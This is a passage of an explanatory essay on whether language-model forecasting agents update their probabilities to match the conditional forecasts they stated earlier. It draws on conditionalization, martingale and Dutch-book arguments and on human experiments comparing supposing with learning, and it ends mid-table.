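# Do language model forecasters update the way they said they would?

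## What a conditional forecast promises, and who is making them

A forecasting agent is a language model that uses search and other tools to research a question about the future, then returns a probability. The questions usually have a deadline and a yes-or-no answer. One example is whether OpenAI will file for a stock-market listing before a certain date. Several companies now sell these forecasts, and by late 2026 the best agents were roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters.

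Some agents also answer conditional questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" The answer implies that if the agent later learns that X has happened, and learns nothing else relevant, its probability for Y should be the one it gave beforehand. Anyone can check this once X has happened, but few researchers have done so directly. Most of the evidence on whether language models update the way they said they would comes from studies of related questions.

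### From a question to a probability

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a general pattern in which an agent starts from the information available at some date, alternates between reasoning and tool use, and ends with a forecast. The simplest agents barely repeat this cycle. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for bots, enters its own bots, which work from a single prompt. The prompt contains the question, some background, the exact criteria for a "yes", a summary of recent news and the date. The model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes, then give a probability on the last line.

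More elaborate agents search, reconsider and search again. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one that keeps a "belief state": a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and a list of open questions. At each step the model reads what it has gathered, rewrites the belief state and picks an action, such as searching the web or opening a page. It can take at most ten steps and may submit its forecast early.

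One of Murphy's examples is the question of whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. The site did not make the change in time. In one run the probability started at 0.50 and dropped to 0.05 after the first search, on the grounds that attempts at renaming usually fail. It rose to 0.65 when the model found the executive order and evidence that Google Maps had changed its label. Several more searches turned up nothing decisive, but at submission the forecast fell to 0.28 without any new search result. The model had already found signs that the site used static map images, which someone has to edit by hand, but gave them weight only at the end.

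The other four runs on the same question missed this point. The five forecasts averaged 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.20. This run-to-run noise, the spread of a model's answers to the same question, makes it harder to tell whether an agent changed its forecast because of the news. Murphy usually averages five runs to reduce the noise. The belief state also seems to reduce it for some models. On questions from prediction markets, it cut the typical spread from about 0.10 to 0.03 for two Gemini models, but it did not reduce the spread for GPT-5.4.

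### Forty, seventy, fifty-five

Suppose we ask an agent in March whether a central bank will cut interest rates in June (event Y), and it answers 40%. This is its prior forecast, the probability it gives before a particular piece of evidence arrives. Here the evidence is the unemployment figure due in May, and X is the event that the figure is above 5%. The agent gives X a probability of 25%, and puts the chance of a rate cut at 70% if X happens and 30% if it doesn't. The 70% is a stated conditional forecast, the probability the agent says Y would have if X happened, stated before the outcome of X is known.

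In the usual notation, P(Y|X) means the probability of Y given X. The four numbers fit together, because the forecast for Y has to be the average of the two branches, weighted by how likely each branch is:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) + P(not X) × P(Y|not X)

0.40 = 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30

In May the unemployment figure comes out above 5%. The agent researches the question again and returns 55%, its posterior forecast. The update gap is the posterior forecast minus the stated conditional forecast, here 55 − 70 = −15 percentage points. The agent moved its forecast in the direction it had said it would, but only half as far.

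Percentage points are a poor measure of changes in a forecast when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Going from 50% to 54% is a small change of mind, while going from 95% to 99% cuts the chance of being wrong from 5% to 1%. Forecasting researchers therefore often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale.

| | Probability | Odds, p/(1−p) | Log-odds |
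|---|---|---|---|
| Prior forecast | 0.40 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Stated conditional forecast | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| Posterior forecast | 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 |

The agent announced a move of 1.25 in log-odds but made one of 0.61, about 48% as large. The update gap on this scale is −0.65. In March, the agent's forecasts implied that a high unemployment figure should multiply the odds of a rate cut by 3.5. In May, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.8, as if the same figure were much weaker evidence.

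A single case like this proves little. If individual runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 14, so a gap of 15 points could easily be noise. Averaging five independent runs on each side of the comparison reduces that standard deviation to about 6. The agent may also have read other news between March and May.

Still, the way these agents work gives no reason to expect the gap to be zero. Murphy writes that in the belief-state agent "the actual update is just an LLM forward pass", meaning that the model reads the evidence and writes a new number. The program never looks up an earlier conditional forecast or applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Murphy also tried a stricter design, in which a language model rated how typical each batch of search results would look if the answer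 were yes, and again if it were no. The program then converted the two ratings into a log-odds step and added up the steps, scaled down to avoid counting overlapping evidence twice.

The stricter design produced less accurate forecasts. Accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 80 questions, the best version of the explicit arithmetic scored about 0.117 and the ordinary agent about 0.088, even though Murphy had tuned the scaling on those same questions, which favours the arithmetic. Other designs fall between these two in strictness. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes an agent that takes a base probability from a quantitative model, then adjusts it factor by factor, leaving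 a record that readers can audit.

### Who sells conditional forecasts, and what buyers do with them

Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, explains that the user supplies an outcome and a condition, and the system forecasts the outcome twice, once with the condition true and once with it false. The system produces both forecasts together to keep them coherent. The output contains these two forecasts instead of the ordinary one, so a customer who wants to check the sum above has to ask separately for the chance of Y and the chance of X. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists two more companies, Preseen and Mantic, that offer conditional forecasts as an explicit feature.

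Language model agents are cheap enough to make conditional forecasts practical in bulk. In a trial described in Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's agent took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It cited 212 sources and answered 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with a record of exceptional accuracy) gave 5–10%. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so few organisations would hire one to give a probability under each of twenty scenarios.

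People who buy such numbers will presumably plan on them. A company might read the 70% in March and decide to delay refinancing its debt if the unemployment figure is high, because a rate cut would then be likely. In May the figure is high, but the same agent now puts the probability of a cut at 55%, so the company's plan relies on a probability the agent no longer gives. The 55% may be the better estimate, but then the company should have had it in March, when it was making the plan.

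Conditional forecasts also let researchers test whether an agent updates as it said it would, long before they can score the forecast itself. Nobody will know until 2040 whether 7% was a sensible answer about respiratory infections. But suppose the agent had also given a probability conditional on a nasal spray against colds passing a large trial by 2029. If one does, a second run will show within minutes whether the agent's new probability matches its conditional one.

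For this check, the "if" in a conditional forecast has to mean "if we learn that". Alexander's example is a forecast of the economy if the Democrats win an election. The party might win because the economy is already bad, so a Democratic victory can make a bad economy more likely in the forecast without causing one. An agent that later learns of the victory should take into account everything the victory is evidence of, so the conditional forecast should too. FutureSearch directs customers to a different tool when they control the condition, because they then want to know what their action would cause.

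### How accurate the agents are on ordinary questions

Most published results are for questions without conditions, and on these the bots have improved quickly. Alexander reports that the models of about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions. Metaculus compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, whose answers it hides from the bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found the professionals ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August in a separate open contest, the summer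 Metaculus Cup.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human data is a snapshot from July 2024 of individuals who worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts.

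The objection has some merit, and the institute lists the age of the human baseline as a caveat. But ForecastBench is not the only evidence for near-parity, since the Metaculus professionals answered the same new questions as the bots. Neither comparison measures how forecasters revise their forecasts, so an agent could do well on both and still depart from its own conditional forecasts.

Some of a forecaster's accuracy may also come from market prices it is given. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied the current market forecast when its prompt included one, with a correlation of 0.994 between the two. Murphy's agent also receives the market price on such questions. A market price for Y is often available both before and after X happens, but a price for Y given X is rare. Such an agent might therefore work out its conditional forecast of 70% unaided in March, then take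 its 55% largely from the market in May, after X has happened. The update gap would then measure how far the model's own forecast is from the market's.

Many other accuracy figures come from pastcasting, which tests a forecaster on events that have already resolved, using only information from before they happened. It saves months of waiting. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) used it in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* to test agents built on eight recent models, and found that the leading agents matched the market consensus on 54 questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

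In a pastcast, search results can leak the answer to the model. *ForecastGym* (2026) measured this effect on 60 settled questions. Forecasts based on search results saved at the time had a Brier score of 0.224. When the same search engine was run later, with a filter meant to exclude anything published after the forecast date, its results still revealed the answer to 60% of the questions, and the score improved to 0.137. A second engine revealed 92% of the answers, and the score improved to 0.080. Stronger defences can reduce the leaks. Murphy combined four layers, and an audit flagged later information in only 1.5% of the remaining search results. In *ForecastGym*'s main comparison, five recent general-purpose models all did significantly worse than the market. The best scored 0.208 on its final forecasts, against 0.176 for the market. This is a reason to trust live results over pastcasts,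 but it does not contradict the findings of near-parity, because these models were not the specialised systems at the top of the tournaments. Leaks would be especially damaging in a test of conditional forecasts, because an agent that has already seen signs of X is no longer treating X as hypothetical.

### Coherent, accurate, or kept

Researchers can ask whether an agent's conditional forecasts are coherent, whether they are accurate, and whether the agent keeps to them. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

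Here, forecasts made at the same time are coherent if together they obey the laws of probability. The agent's forecasts in the example are coherent because its two branches average to 40%. If it had put the chance of a rate cut without X at 40% instead of 30%, the branches would have averaged to 47.5% and contradicted its own forecast of 40%. A tester can find such errors in March, without waiting for news or outcomes.

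Checking accuracy takes longer because we have to wait to see whether Y happens. Among many forecasts of "70% if X" where X occurred, Y should happen about 70% of the time. If Y happens only 55% of the time, the agent's revised forecast was better than its original one. The revision then helps anyone who reads the forecast in May, but it comes too late for the company that made its plan in March.

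The test of whether an agent keeps to its conditional forecasts compares only the 70% with the 55%. It requires X to happen and the agent to forecast Y again, but it doesn't require the outcome of Y. An agent could pass with badly wrong conditional forecasts, as long as it repeats the error after learning that X happened. The agent in the example fell 15 points short, even though its March forecasts were coherent.

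## Why the later forecast should match the earlier conditional

The laws of probability apply to forecasts made at one time, so they don't connect the agent's 70% in March with its 55% in May. A separate rule, conditionalization, connects forecasts made at different times. Under this rule, someone who learns that X is true, and nothing else, should change their probability of Y to the conditional probability P(Y|X) they held beforehand. P(Y|X) is the probability of X and Y together divided by the probability of X. In the rate-cut example, that is 0.175/0.25, or 0.70.

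### What follows from conditionalization

Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the rule, one for a single update and one for a set of possible updates. The broader version starts from a partition, a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and requires the forecaster to conditionalize on whichever one it learns. In the example, the partition consists of unemployment above 5% (X) and unemployment at or below 5% (not X).

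An agent that follows this rule can work out in March what its May forecast will be on average. It will be at one of its two conditional forecasts, 70% or 30%, and their weighted average is its current 40%. The same holds for any partition E₁, …, Eₙ:

Σ P(Eᵢ) × P(Y|Eᵢ) = Σ P(Y and Eᵢ) = P(Y)

This result is called conservation of expected evidence. A possible rise has to be balanced by a possible fall, though the two need not be equally large or equally likely. Here a one-in-four chance of rising 30 points balances a three-in-four chance of falling 10 points.

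Repeating the step for every later date gives the martingale property. Write p₁, p₂, and so on for successive forecasts of the same event. If the forecaster conditionalizes each time, then

E[pₜ₊₁ | p₁, …, pₜ] = pₜ

Given all the forecasts so far, the next one should on average equal the current one. Each forecast is the average of the forecasts it might change to, and this remains true when we group together all the situations with the same forecast history. For example, a forecaster at 40% that expects to be at 50% next week should move to 50% now.

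Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, connect this property with accuracy. They call a sequence of forecasts calibrated if each forecast matches how often the event happens, given all the forecasts up to that point. They prove that a sequence is calibrated exactly when it forms a martingale with the outcome (1 or 0) added as the last term, and they derive a statistical test from this. The economist William Nordhaus had earlier proposed checking whether revisions average zero and are uncorrelated with each other.

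These checks need no conditional forecasts, so they are easy to run on existing records. But the martingale property is a weaker requirement than conditionalization. Suppose the agent goes to 55% after a high unemployment figure and to 35% after a low one, instead of the 70% and 30% it stated. Its forecasts still average 40% (0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.40), so its average revision is zero, as the martingale property requires, yet it departs from its conditional forecast in both cases. Comparing the forecasts with outcomes might reveal the problem, because if the March numbers were right, the bank would cut rates in 70% of the cases where the agent said 55%.

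If the agent goes to 55% after a high figure but keeps to 30% after a low one, its average May forecast is 36.25%. Anyone who knew this in March could predict an average drop of 3.75 points.

### A Dutch book over time

The best-known argument for conditionalization shows how that predictable drop can lose an agent money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who used it to argue that probabilities held at one time should obey the laws of probability. David Lewis extended the argument to changes in probabilities over time. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), he proved that in certain natural learning situations a bookmaker can exploit an agent that follows any updating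 rule other than conditionalization. Paul Teller published the proof in 1973 and credited Lewis. Lewis's own account, *Why conditionalize?*, appears in his collected papers.

For the argument, we assume that the agent treats its probabilities as fair prices and will buy or sell at them. The bookmaker proposes three trades:

- In March, the agent pays $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if the bank cuts rates. The bookmaker refunds the price if unemployment is not above 5%. This is fair by the agent's stated conditional forecast.
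- Also in March, the agent pays $0.0375 for a ticket worth $0.15 if unemployment is above 5%. This is fair because the agent gives that event a probability of 25%.
- In May, if unemployment is above 5%, the agent sells the rate-cut ticket back for $0.55, its new fair price.

| | Unemployment above 5% | Unemployment at or below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-cut ticket, bought in March | −$0.70 | $0 (refunded) |
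| Rate-cut ticket, sold back in May | +$0.55 | no trade |
| Side bet on unemployment | +$0.1125 | −$0.0375 |
| Total | −$0.0375 | −$0.0375 |

The agent no longer owns the rate-cut ticket in June, so its loss doesn't depend on whether the bank cuts rates. Without the side bet, the agent would lose 15 cents if unemployment was high and nothing otherwise. With the side bet, it loses the same amount in both cases. This certain loss is the update gap multiplied by the probability of high unemployment, or 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375, which equals the predictable drop in the forecast.

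The bookmaker can also guarantee a profit from a gap in the other direction by reversing the trades. In an example from Talbott's (2008) *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, the agent sells a bet for 50 cents and later buys it back for 60. With a side bet that costs 2 cents and pays 10, the agent loses 2 cents in every case.

One objection is that the bookmaker has to know in March what the agent will do in May. If the agent went to 85% instead of 55%, the same trades would earn the agent about 26 cents when unemployment was high. A bookmaker who can't predict the direction of the gap doesn't know whether to sell the conditional ticket or buy it. So the argument doesn't seem to apply to agents that depart unpredictably from their conditional forecasts.

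One reply is that the argument concerns rules for updating. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) describes conditionalization as a norm about how an agent should plan to update. A plan exists in March, so the bookmaker can in principle know it then. If someone plans to conditionalize and then fails to do so in May, that is a mistake, but this argument doesn't show why.

Another reply treats openness to a sure loss as a sign of inconsistency, as Ramsey and de Finetti did. The agent is inconsistent because it puts two prices on the same ticket in the same circumstances: 70 cents when it considers a high figure in advance and 55 cents when the figure arrives. This reply doesn't depend on the agent actually losing money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an agent can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every trade would give it a sure gain.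 This reply is more convincing, but it assumes that an agent's judgments in March and May ought to agree, which a critic of conditionalization would dispute.

The objection is also weaker for language models than for people. The weights and the prompt act as the updating rule, even though nobody has written the rule down. A bookmaker with access to the same model could predict its later forecast by showing it a made-up report of high unemployment in March and running it twenty times. The prediction would not be perfect, since the model might respond differently to real news and its answers vary between runs. The agent would therefore sometimes make money on a single question, but it would almost certainly lose money over hundreds of independent questions with the same average gap.

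### Trusting a later forecast

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a related principle called reflection. In the version Huttegger uses, today's probability should be the average of the probabilities one might hold later, weighted by how likely one thinks each is. An agent that is certain it will conditionalize on a partition satisfies the principle automatically. But reflection also covers later beliefs formed in other ways, and it can fail for those. Someone who expects to be drunk at midnight, and to be 90% sure then of driving home safely, has no reason to be 90% sure now. Huttegger lists forgetting, manipulation and misinformation as other cases where the principle fails.

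A Dutch book argument can also be made for reflection, so these counterexamples cast doubt on Dutch book arguments that use bets made at different times. David Christensen raised a general form of this worry in 1991 by comparing a person at two times with a husband and wife. If the couple disagree about the chance of some event, a bookmaker can trade with each of them and take a sure profit from the pair, but nobody thinks that spouses must agree about everything. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate convincing Dutch book arguments from misleading ones, which classifies the argument for conditionalization as convincing and the one for reflection as misleading. A later paper, *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, disputes the test, arguing that it demands too much of agents and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

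For forecasting agents, the dispute matters mainly for what we ask them. In March, an agent could forecast that a rate cut is 70% likely if unemployment is high, and also predict that in that case it will say 55% in May, because columns by opponents of a cut will have swayed it too much. Both answers could be sensible, because "How likely is Y if X happens?" and "What will you say about Y if X happens?" are different questions. They have the same answer only for an agent that expects to handle the evidence well. Conditionalization applies to the answer to the first question.

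### When a mismatch is no fault

Even a perfect forecaster will often show an update gap, because the rule applies to someone who learns X and nothing else. In May, the agent learns the exact unemployment figure, not just that it is above 5%. Suppose that in March the agent would have forecast a 55% chance of a rate cut if the figure was only slightly above 5%, and 80% if it was well above, and that it gave the first case a 40% chance, given X. Its forecast for a rate cut given X would then be 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.70. If the figure turns out to be 5.1%, the agent should forecast 55%, so conditionalization requires a gap of 15 points.

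But the gap would have been +10 points if the figure had been well above 5%, and the two cases average out to zero under the agent's own probabilities. So extra information can explain a large gap on one question, but it can't explain why an agent consistently falls short across many questions, unless its probabilities for that information were badly off.

#### How the agent came to hear of X

The way a fact is reported can be evidence too. The standard example is the Monty Hall problem. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, A, B or C, and the contestant picks A. The host knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door other than A. If B and C are both empty, he picks one of them at random. This time he opens C.

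Before the show, we could have asked the contestant, "If the prize isn't behind C, how likely is it to be behind A?" The right answer is 1/2, because A and B are equally likely. But the right answer after the host opens C is 1/3:

| Prize behind | Prior | Chance that the host opens C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The probability that the prize is behind A and the host opens C is 1/6, and the total probability that he opens C is 1/2, so the probability of A given that he opens C is 1/3. The contestant's answer correctly fell from 1/2 to 1/3 because the host is twice as likely to open C when the prize is behind B as when it is behind A. Being told X has the same effect as learning only that X is true when, and only when, the report is equally likely in every situation where X is true.

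"Not behind B" and "not behind C" don't form a partition, because they overlap: both are true when the prize is behind A. The contestant should instead conditionalize on "the host opens B" or "the host opens C", which don't overlap. Huttegger cites results showing that an agent which conditionalizes on overlapping propositions is itself open to a Dutch book over time. A company that has run several drug trials and chooses which one to announce is like the host. An agent learns less from the company's announcement that a trial succeeded than from the bare fact that this particular trial succeeded.

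Distrust of a source can also produce a gap. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a text message asking for money. If it comes from a relative, it suggests that the relative is in trouble, but an acquaintance is so unlikely to make the same request that a scam becomes the better explanation. In the paper's model, a person assigns probability τ, their degree of trust, to the signal coming from the advertised source, and the remaining probability to its coming from some other process.

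Applied to the rate cut, the model can account for the whole gap. Suppose the agent reads about the high unemployment figure on an unfamiliar website. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the site is honest and a 20% chance that it would publish the same alarming story whatever the figure was. If unemployment is above 5% (probability 0.25), the story appears either way. If it isn't (probability 0.75), the story appears only if the site is dishonest, which adds 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15. So the agent expected to see the story with probability 0.40, and having seen it, should be 0.25/0.40 = 62.5% sure that unemployment is really above 5%. Its forecast for a rate cut should then be

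0.625 × 0.70 + 0.375 × 0.30 = 0.55

An agent with these suspicions makes no mistake by stopping at 55%. The story also lowers the agent's trust in the site from 80% to 50%, since a dishonest site was four times as likely to publish it. If X had been ten times less likely but just as strong a sign of a rate cut, the same story would have raised the agent's forecast only from 40% to about 43%. So we should expect larger gaps after surprising events, at least until an official source confirms them. When the reports turn out to be true, gaps from distrust are all in the same direction, unlike gaps from extra information.

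#### What the question meant

Some mismatches come from a vaguely worded condition. If the condition was "unemployment rises sharply", the agent may have based its forecast on a rate of 6% in March, while whoever checks the forecast counts 5.1% as a sharp rise. The earlier and later forecasts are then conditioned on different events.

The word "if" can also be read in two ways. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, illustrate this with the assassination of President Kennedy. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, because we know that Kennedy was shot. But if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would probably have left Dallas unharmed. In the first case, we consider what we would believe on learning that the supposition was true, and the standard rule for this is conditionalization. In the second, we consider how things would be if the supposition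 were made true. A standard rule for this is Lewis's imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world where the supposition is false to the most similar world where it is true.

The two rules can give very different numbers. Suppose, as an extreme case, that high unemployment is a sign of a weak economy, and so of a rate cut, but the bank ignores the unemployment figure itself. Changing only the figure would then not change the bank's decision in any possible world, so imaging gives a rate cut a 40% probability, the same as the prior. Conditionalization still gives 70%. An agent that answered "if unemployment were pushed above 5%" in March, and then learned in May that it was above 5%, could show a 30-point gap between its two forecasts with no error in either.

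#### A better argument

The agent may also think of something in May that it missed in March. Murphy's agent did this with the WorldAtlas question, when it gave weight to evidence it already had. The usual theory doesn't allow for such changes because it assumes the reasoner has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows. No real forecaster does this, and one that finds a better argument should use it.

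This excuse is a weaker defense of the March forecast than the others. In March, a company that planned around the 70% could not have known the exact unemployment figure, so it can't complain if that figure changed the forecast. But the better argument was already available in March, and more thorough reasoning might have found it. Although the revision is right, the conditional forecast was worse than it needed to be.

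### Testing an agent against itself

Almost any single change of forecast could have an innocent explanation. Huttegger presents a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell on when a change from one set of probabilities to another can be represented as conditionalizing on some proposition, possibly one the agent could not express. With finitely many possibilities, the only requirement is that the agent doesn't give positive probability to something it had previously ruled out. Moves from 40% to 55% and from 40% to 3% both meet this requirement.

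The requirement becomes stricter when we know all the forecasts the agent might have moved to. Huttegger proves that the whole set can be represented as conditionalizing on a partition exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors. If the agent would move to 55% after one kind of news and to 30% after the other, weights of 40% and 60% satisfy this condition, because 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.40. These are the numbers from the suspicious agent above, which expected to see the website's story with probability 0.40. But suppose the agent is certain in May whether unemployment was above 5%. Its forecast for X is then part of the record and fixes the weights at 25% and 75%. The average is now 36.25% instead of 40%, so no such representation exists. The more forecasts an agent has to state in advance, the fewer sets of later forecasts can be represented as conditionalizing.

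Noor and Yang give the general result, which they trace to work by Paolo Ghirardato in 2002. An agent ranks bets before it receives a signal, including bets that take effect only if a particular signal arrives, and ranks bets again afterwards. The agent is dynamically consistent if, whenever it preferred bet f to bet g in the event of signal s, it still prefers f to g once s has arrived. They prove that an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, using its own view of how likely each signal is in each state of the world.

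In the proof, the agent compares bets f and g before the signal using its conditional probabilities given s, and afterwards using its new probabilities. If it ranks every pair of bets the same way both times, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. The agent's earlier probabilities then determine its view of how signals arise, which is the joint probability of the signal and the state divided by the probability of the state.

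An agent can be perfectly Bayesian by this standard even if its view of how events are related is completely wrong. For example, an agent that thinks unemployment has nothing to do with interest rates might forecast a 40% chance that unemployment will rise if rates rise, and still forecast 40% after they do. The advantage of this standard is that a tester can check consistency without knowing the right update, which nobody knows for most real events.

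The same result complicates experiments in which the researcher sets the strength of the evidence. If a model changes its forecast less than the textbook answer requires, it may be updating badly, or it may assign some probability to the description it was given being false. Noor and Yang show that this kind of distrust can produce familiar biases. A person who suspects that a signal might come from an uninformative process under-reacts in every case. An observer who knows that the source is reliable would see that person's forecasts drift predictably. For example, the suspicious agent's forecasts average 36.25% if the website is honest, but 40% under the agent's own probabilities.

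Comparing an agent with its own earlier forecasts avoids this problem only if the condition in March describes what the agent will actually see. A suspicious agent should give different answers to "if unemployment is above 5%" and "if an unfamiliar website reports that unemployment is above 5%." If it answers 55% to the second question in March and 55% after reading the story in May, it has kept to its forecast. If it instead answers 70% to that question in March and 55% in May, distrust of the website doesn't explain the gap, because the agent could have allowed for that distrust in March.

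### Whether the norm applies to a language model

All of this assumes that rules of belief revision apply to language models. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that they do not apply to many current models. They accept that a model trained to be truthful can have beliefs, and that its beliefs at any one time should be logically consistent and obey the laws of probability. But conditionalization is a rule for responding to evidence, and they see no clear sense in which a language model has evidence. People get evidence from perception or from what others tell them. A language model's beliefs change when developers fine-tune or edit it, which Hofweber and colleagues regard as an outside intervention rather than the model's own response to reasons.

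The argument is reasonable for changes to a model's weights but much weaker for a forecasting agent, whose weights stay the same while it searches for news, reads articles and revises its forecast in response. Hofweber and colleagues count being told things by others as a source of evidence for people, and reading a news article is an example. An agent that lowers its forecast because a statistics office has published a figure is responding to the content of what it read. Much of what people know about unemployment or interest rates also reached them as text, which weakens the objection that only a being with perception can treat text as testimony.

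A harder problem is whether one agent persists from March to May. The May run usually has no memory of the March run, and neither run changed the model. If conditionalization is a rule for how a single mind should update over time, it's unclear which mind the rule would apply to.

Huttegger discusses a view, due to Timothy Williamson and Sarah Moss, that doesn't require a persisting mind. On this view, a person's probabilities at any moment should come from conditionalizing an underlying prior on all the evidence they have then, regardless of their past probabilities. If we treat the model's weights as fixing such a prior, the two forecasts should still match. In March, the agent conditionalizes the prior on what it has read and on the supposition that X is true. In May, it conditionalizes the same prior on what it has read by then and on X itself. If it has found the same articles again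 and learned nothing new except X, both calculations have the same inputs and should give the same answer.

The conditions matter because this view puts few limits on forecasts based on different evidence. Huttegger points out that two sets of probabilities can come from the same prior even if one makes an event certain and the other rules it out. If an agent relied on an article in March but doesn't find it in May, it is like someone who has forgotten evidence, so a gap between its forecasts need not break the rule. If the vendor has replaced the model in the meantime, the forecasts no longer come from the same prior. The gap is then more like the disagreement between the husband and wife in Christensen's example than a failure to update, even if the vendor sells both forecasts under the same name.

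## People revise differently when they suppose and when they learn

Conditionalization requires people to give the same probabilities when they learn X as when they suppose it. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do, using experiments that researchers could repeat on language models with few changes. On the whole, people changed their probabilities more when they learned a fact than when they supposed it, though the difference was often small.

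### Cards and election results

In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) ran three experiments with Princeton University students. They put learners and supposers in separate groups so that nobody could repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent. Each supposer answered the same questions as one of the learners.

The first experiment had 20 students in each group and used five decks of 20 cards. Each card showed a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. The students saw every card in a deck for about half a second, too briefly to count them, then shuffled the deck and drew one card face down. For learners, the experimenter uncovered half of the card, say a green square, and asked how likely the other half was to show a dog. For supposers, the experimenter kept the whole card hidden and asked how likely a dog was, supposing that the square was green.

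Learners were more accurate than supposers. Their answers were off by 9 percentage points on average, against 16 for supposers, and the learner did better in 16 of the 20 pairs. Supposers also gave more extreme answers. Their answers were 19 points away from 50% on average, compared with 14 for learners and about 13 for the correct answers based on the make-up of the decks.

The second experiment used 40 new students and decks in which the colour was a much better clue to the animal. The right answers were about 30 points away from 50%, while learners' answers were 23 points away and supposers' only 18. Supposers again made larger errors (21 points against 13). The results of both experiments make sense if supposers kept less closely to what they had seen of the deck, because random errors push answers away from 50% when the clue is weak, and neglecting a strong clue leaves them too close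 to 50%.

The third experiment is better evidence that supposing has less impact than learning, because it included a control group that showed people's starting estimates. Three groups of 20 students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won (or lost) a particular state in the 1992 presidential election. Learners first watched the experimenter look up the result in another state on a website. Supposers only imagined that result, and the control group heard nothing about another state.

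The average answer was 51% in the control group, 53% among supposers and 64% among learners. Supposing moved the average by 2 points, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.61), while learning moved it by 13. Learners had the best Brier score, 0.18. Supposers scored 0.25, no better than someone who always answers 50%.

The participants were small groups of students at one university, and watching someone look up a result is more vivid than hearing a supposition. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The closest is a larger experiment by three economists, who used a different task.

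### Imagining one ball or both

Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, recruited people in the United Kingdom online and analysed the answers of the 450 who passed a test on the instructions. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose bag A or bag B with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and had to say how likely it was that the ball came from each bag. Aina and colleagues divided them into three groups of 150:

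- One group saw the ball before answering.
- One group answered for a single imagined colour, without seeing the ball.
- One group answered for both colours on the same screen, also without seeing the ball.

This design separates two parts of making a conditional forecast. People have to reason from something they haven't observed, and they may also compare the possible cases. Aina and colleagues call these hypothetical thinking and contrast reasoning. The group that imagined a single colour did only hypothetical thinking.

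The right answer comes from Bayes' rule. Because the bags are equally likely at the start, the odds on bag A after a ball are simply λ, the chance of drawing that colour from A divided by the chance of drawing it from B. If 85% of the balls in A are blue and 15% of those in B, a blue ball has λ = 0.85/0.15 = 5.67, which makes A 85% likely. To measure how far people moved, Aina and colleagues fitted an exponent α:

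odds on A = λ^α, or equivalently, log-odds of A = α × ln λ

An α of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and an α of 0.5 means that people moved half as far as they should in log-odds.

| | Average error | α | Both answers on the same side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the ball | 7.2 points | 0.76 | 6% |
| Imagined both colours | 9.6 points | 0.70 | 8% |
| Imagined one colour | 11.2 points | 0.63 | 14% |

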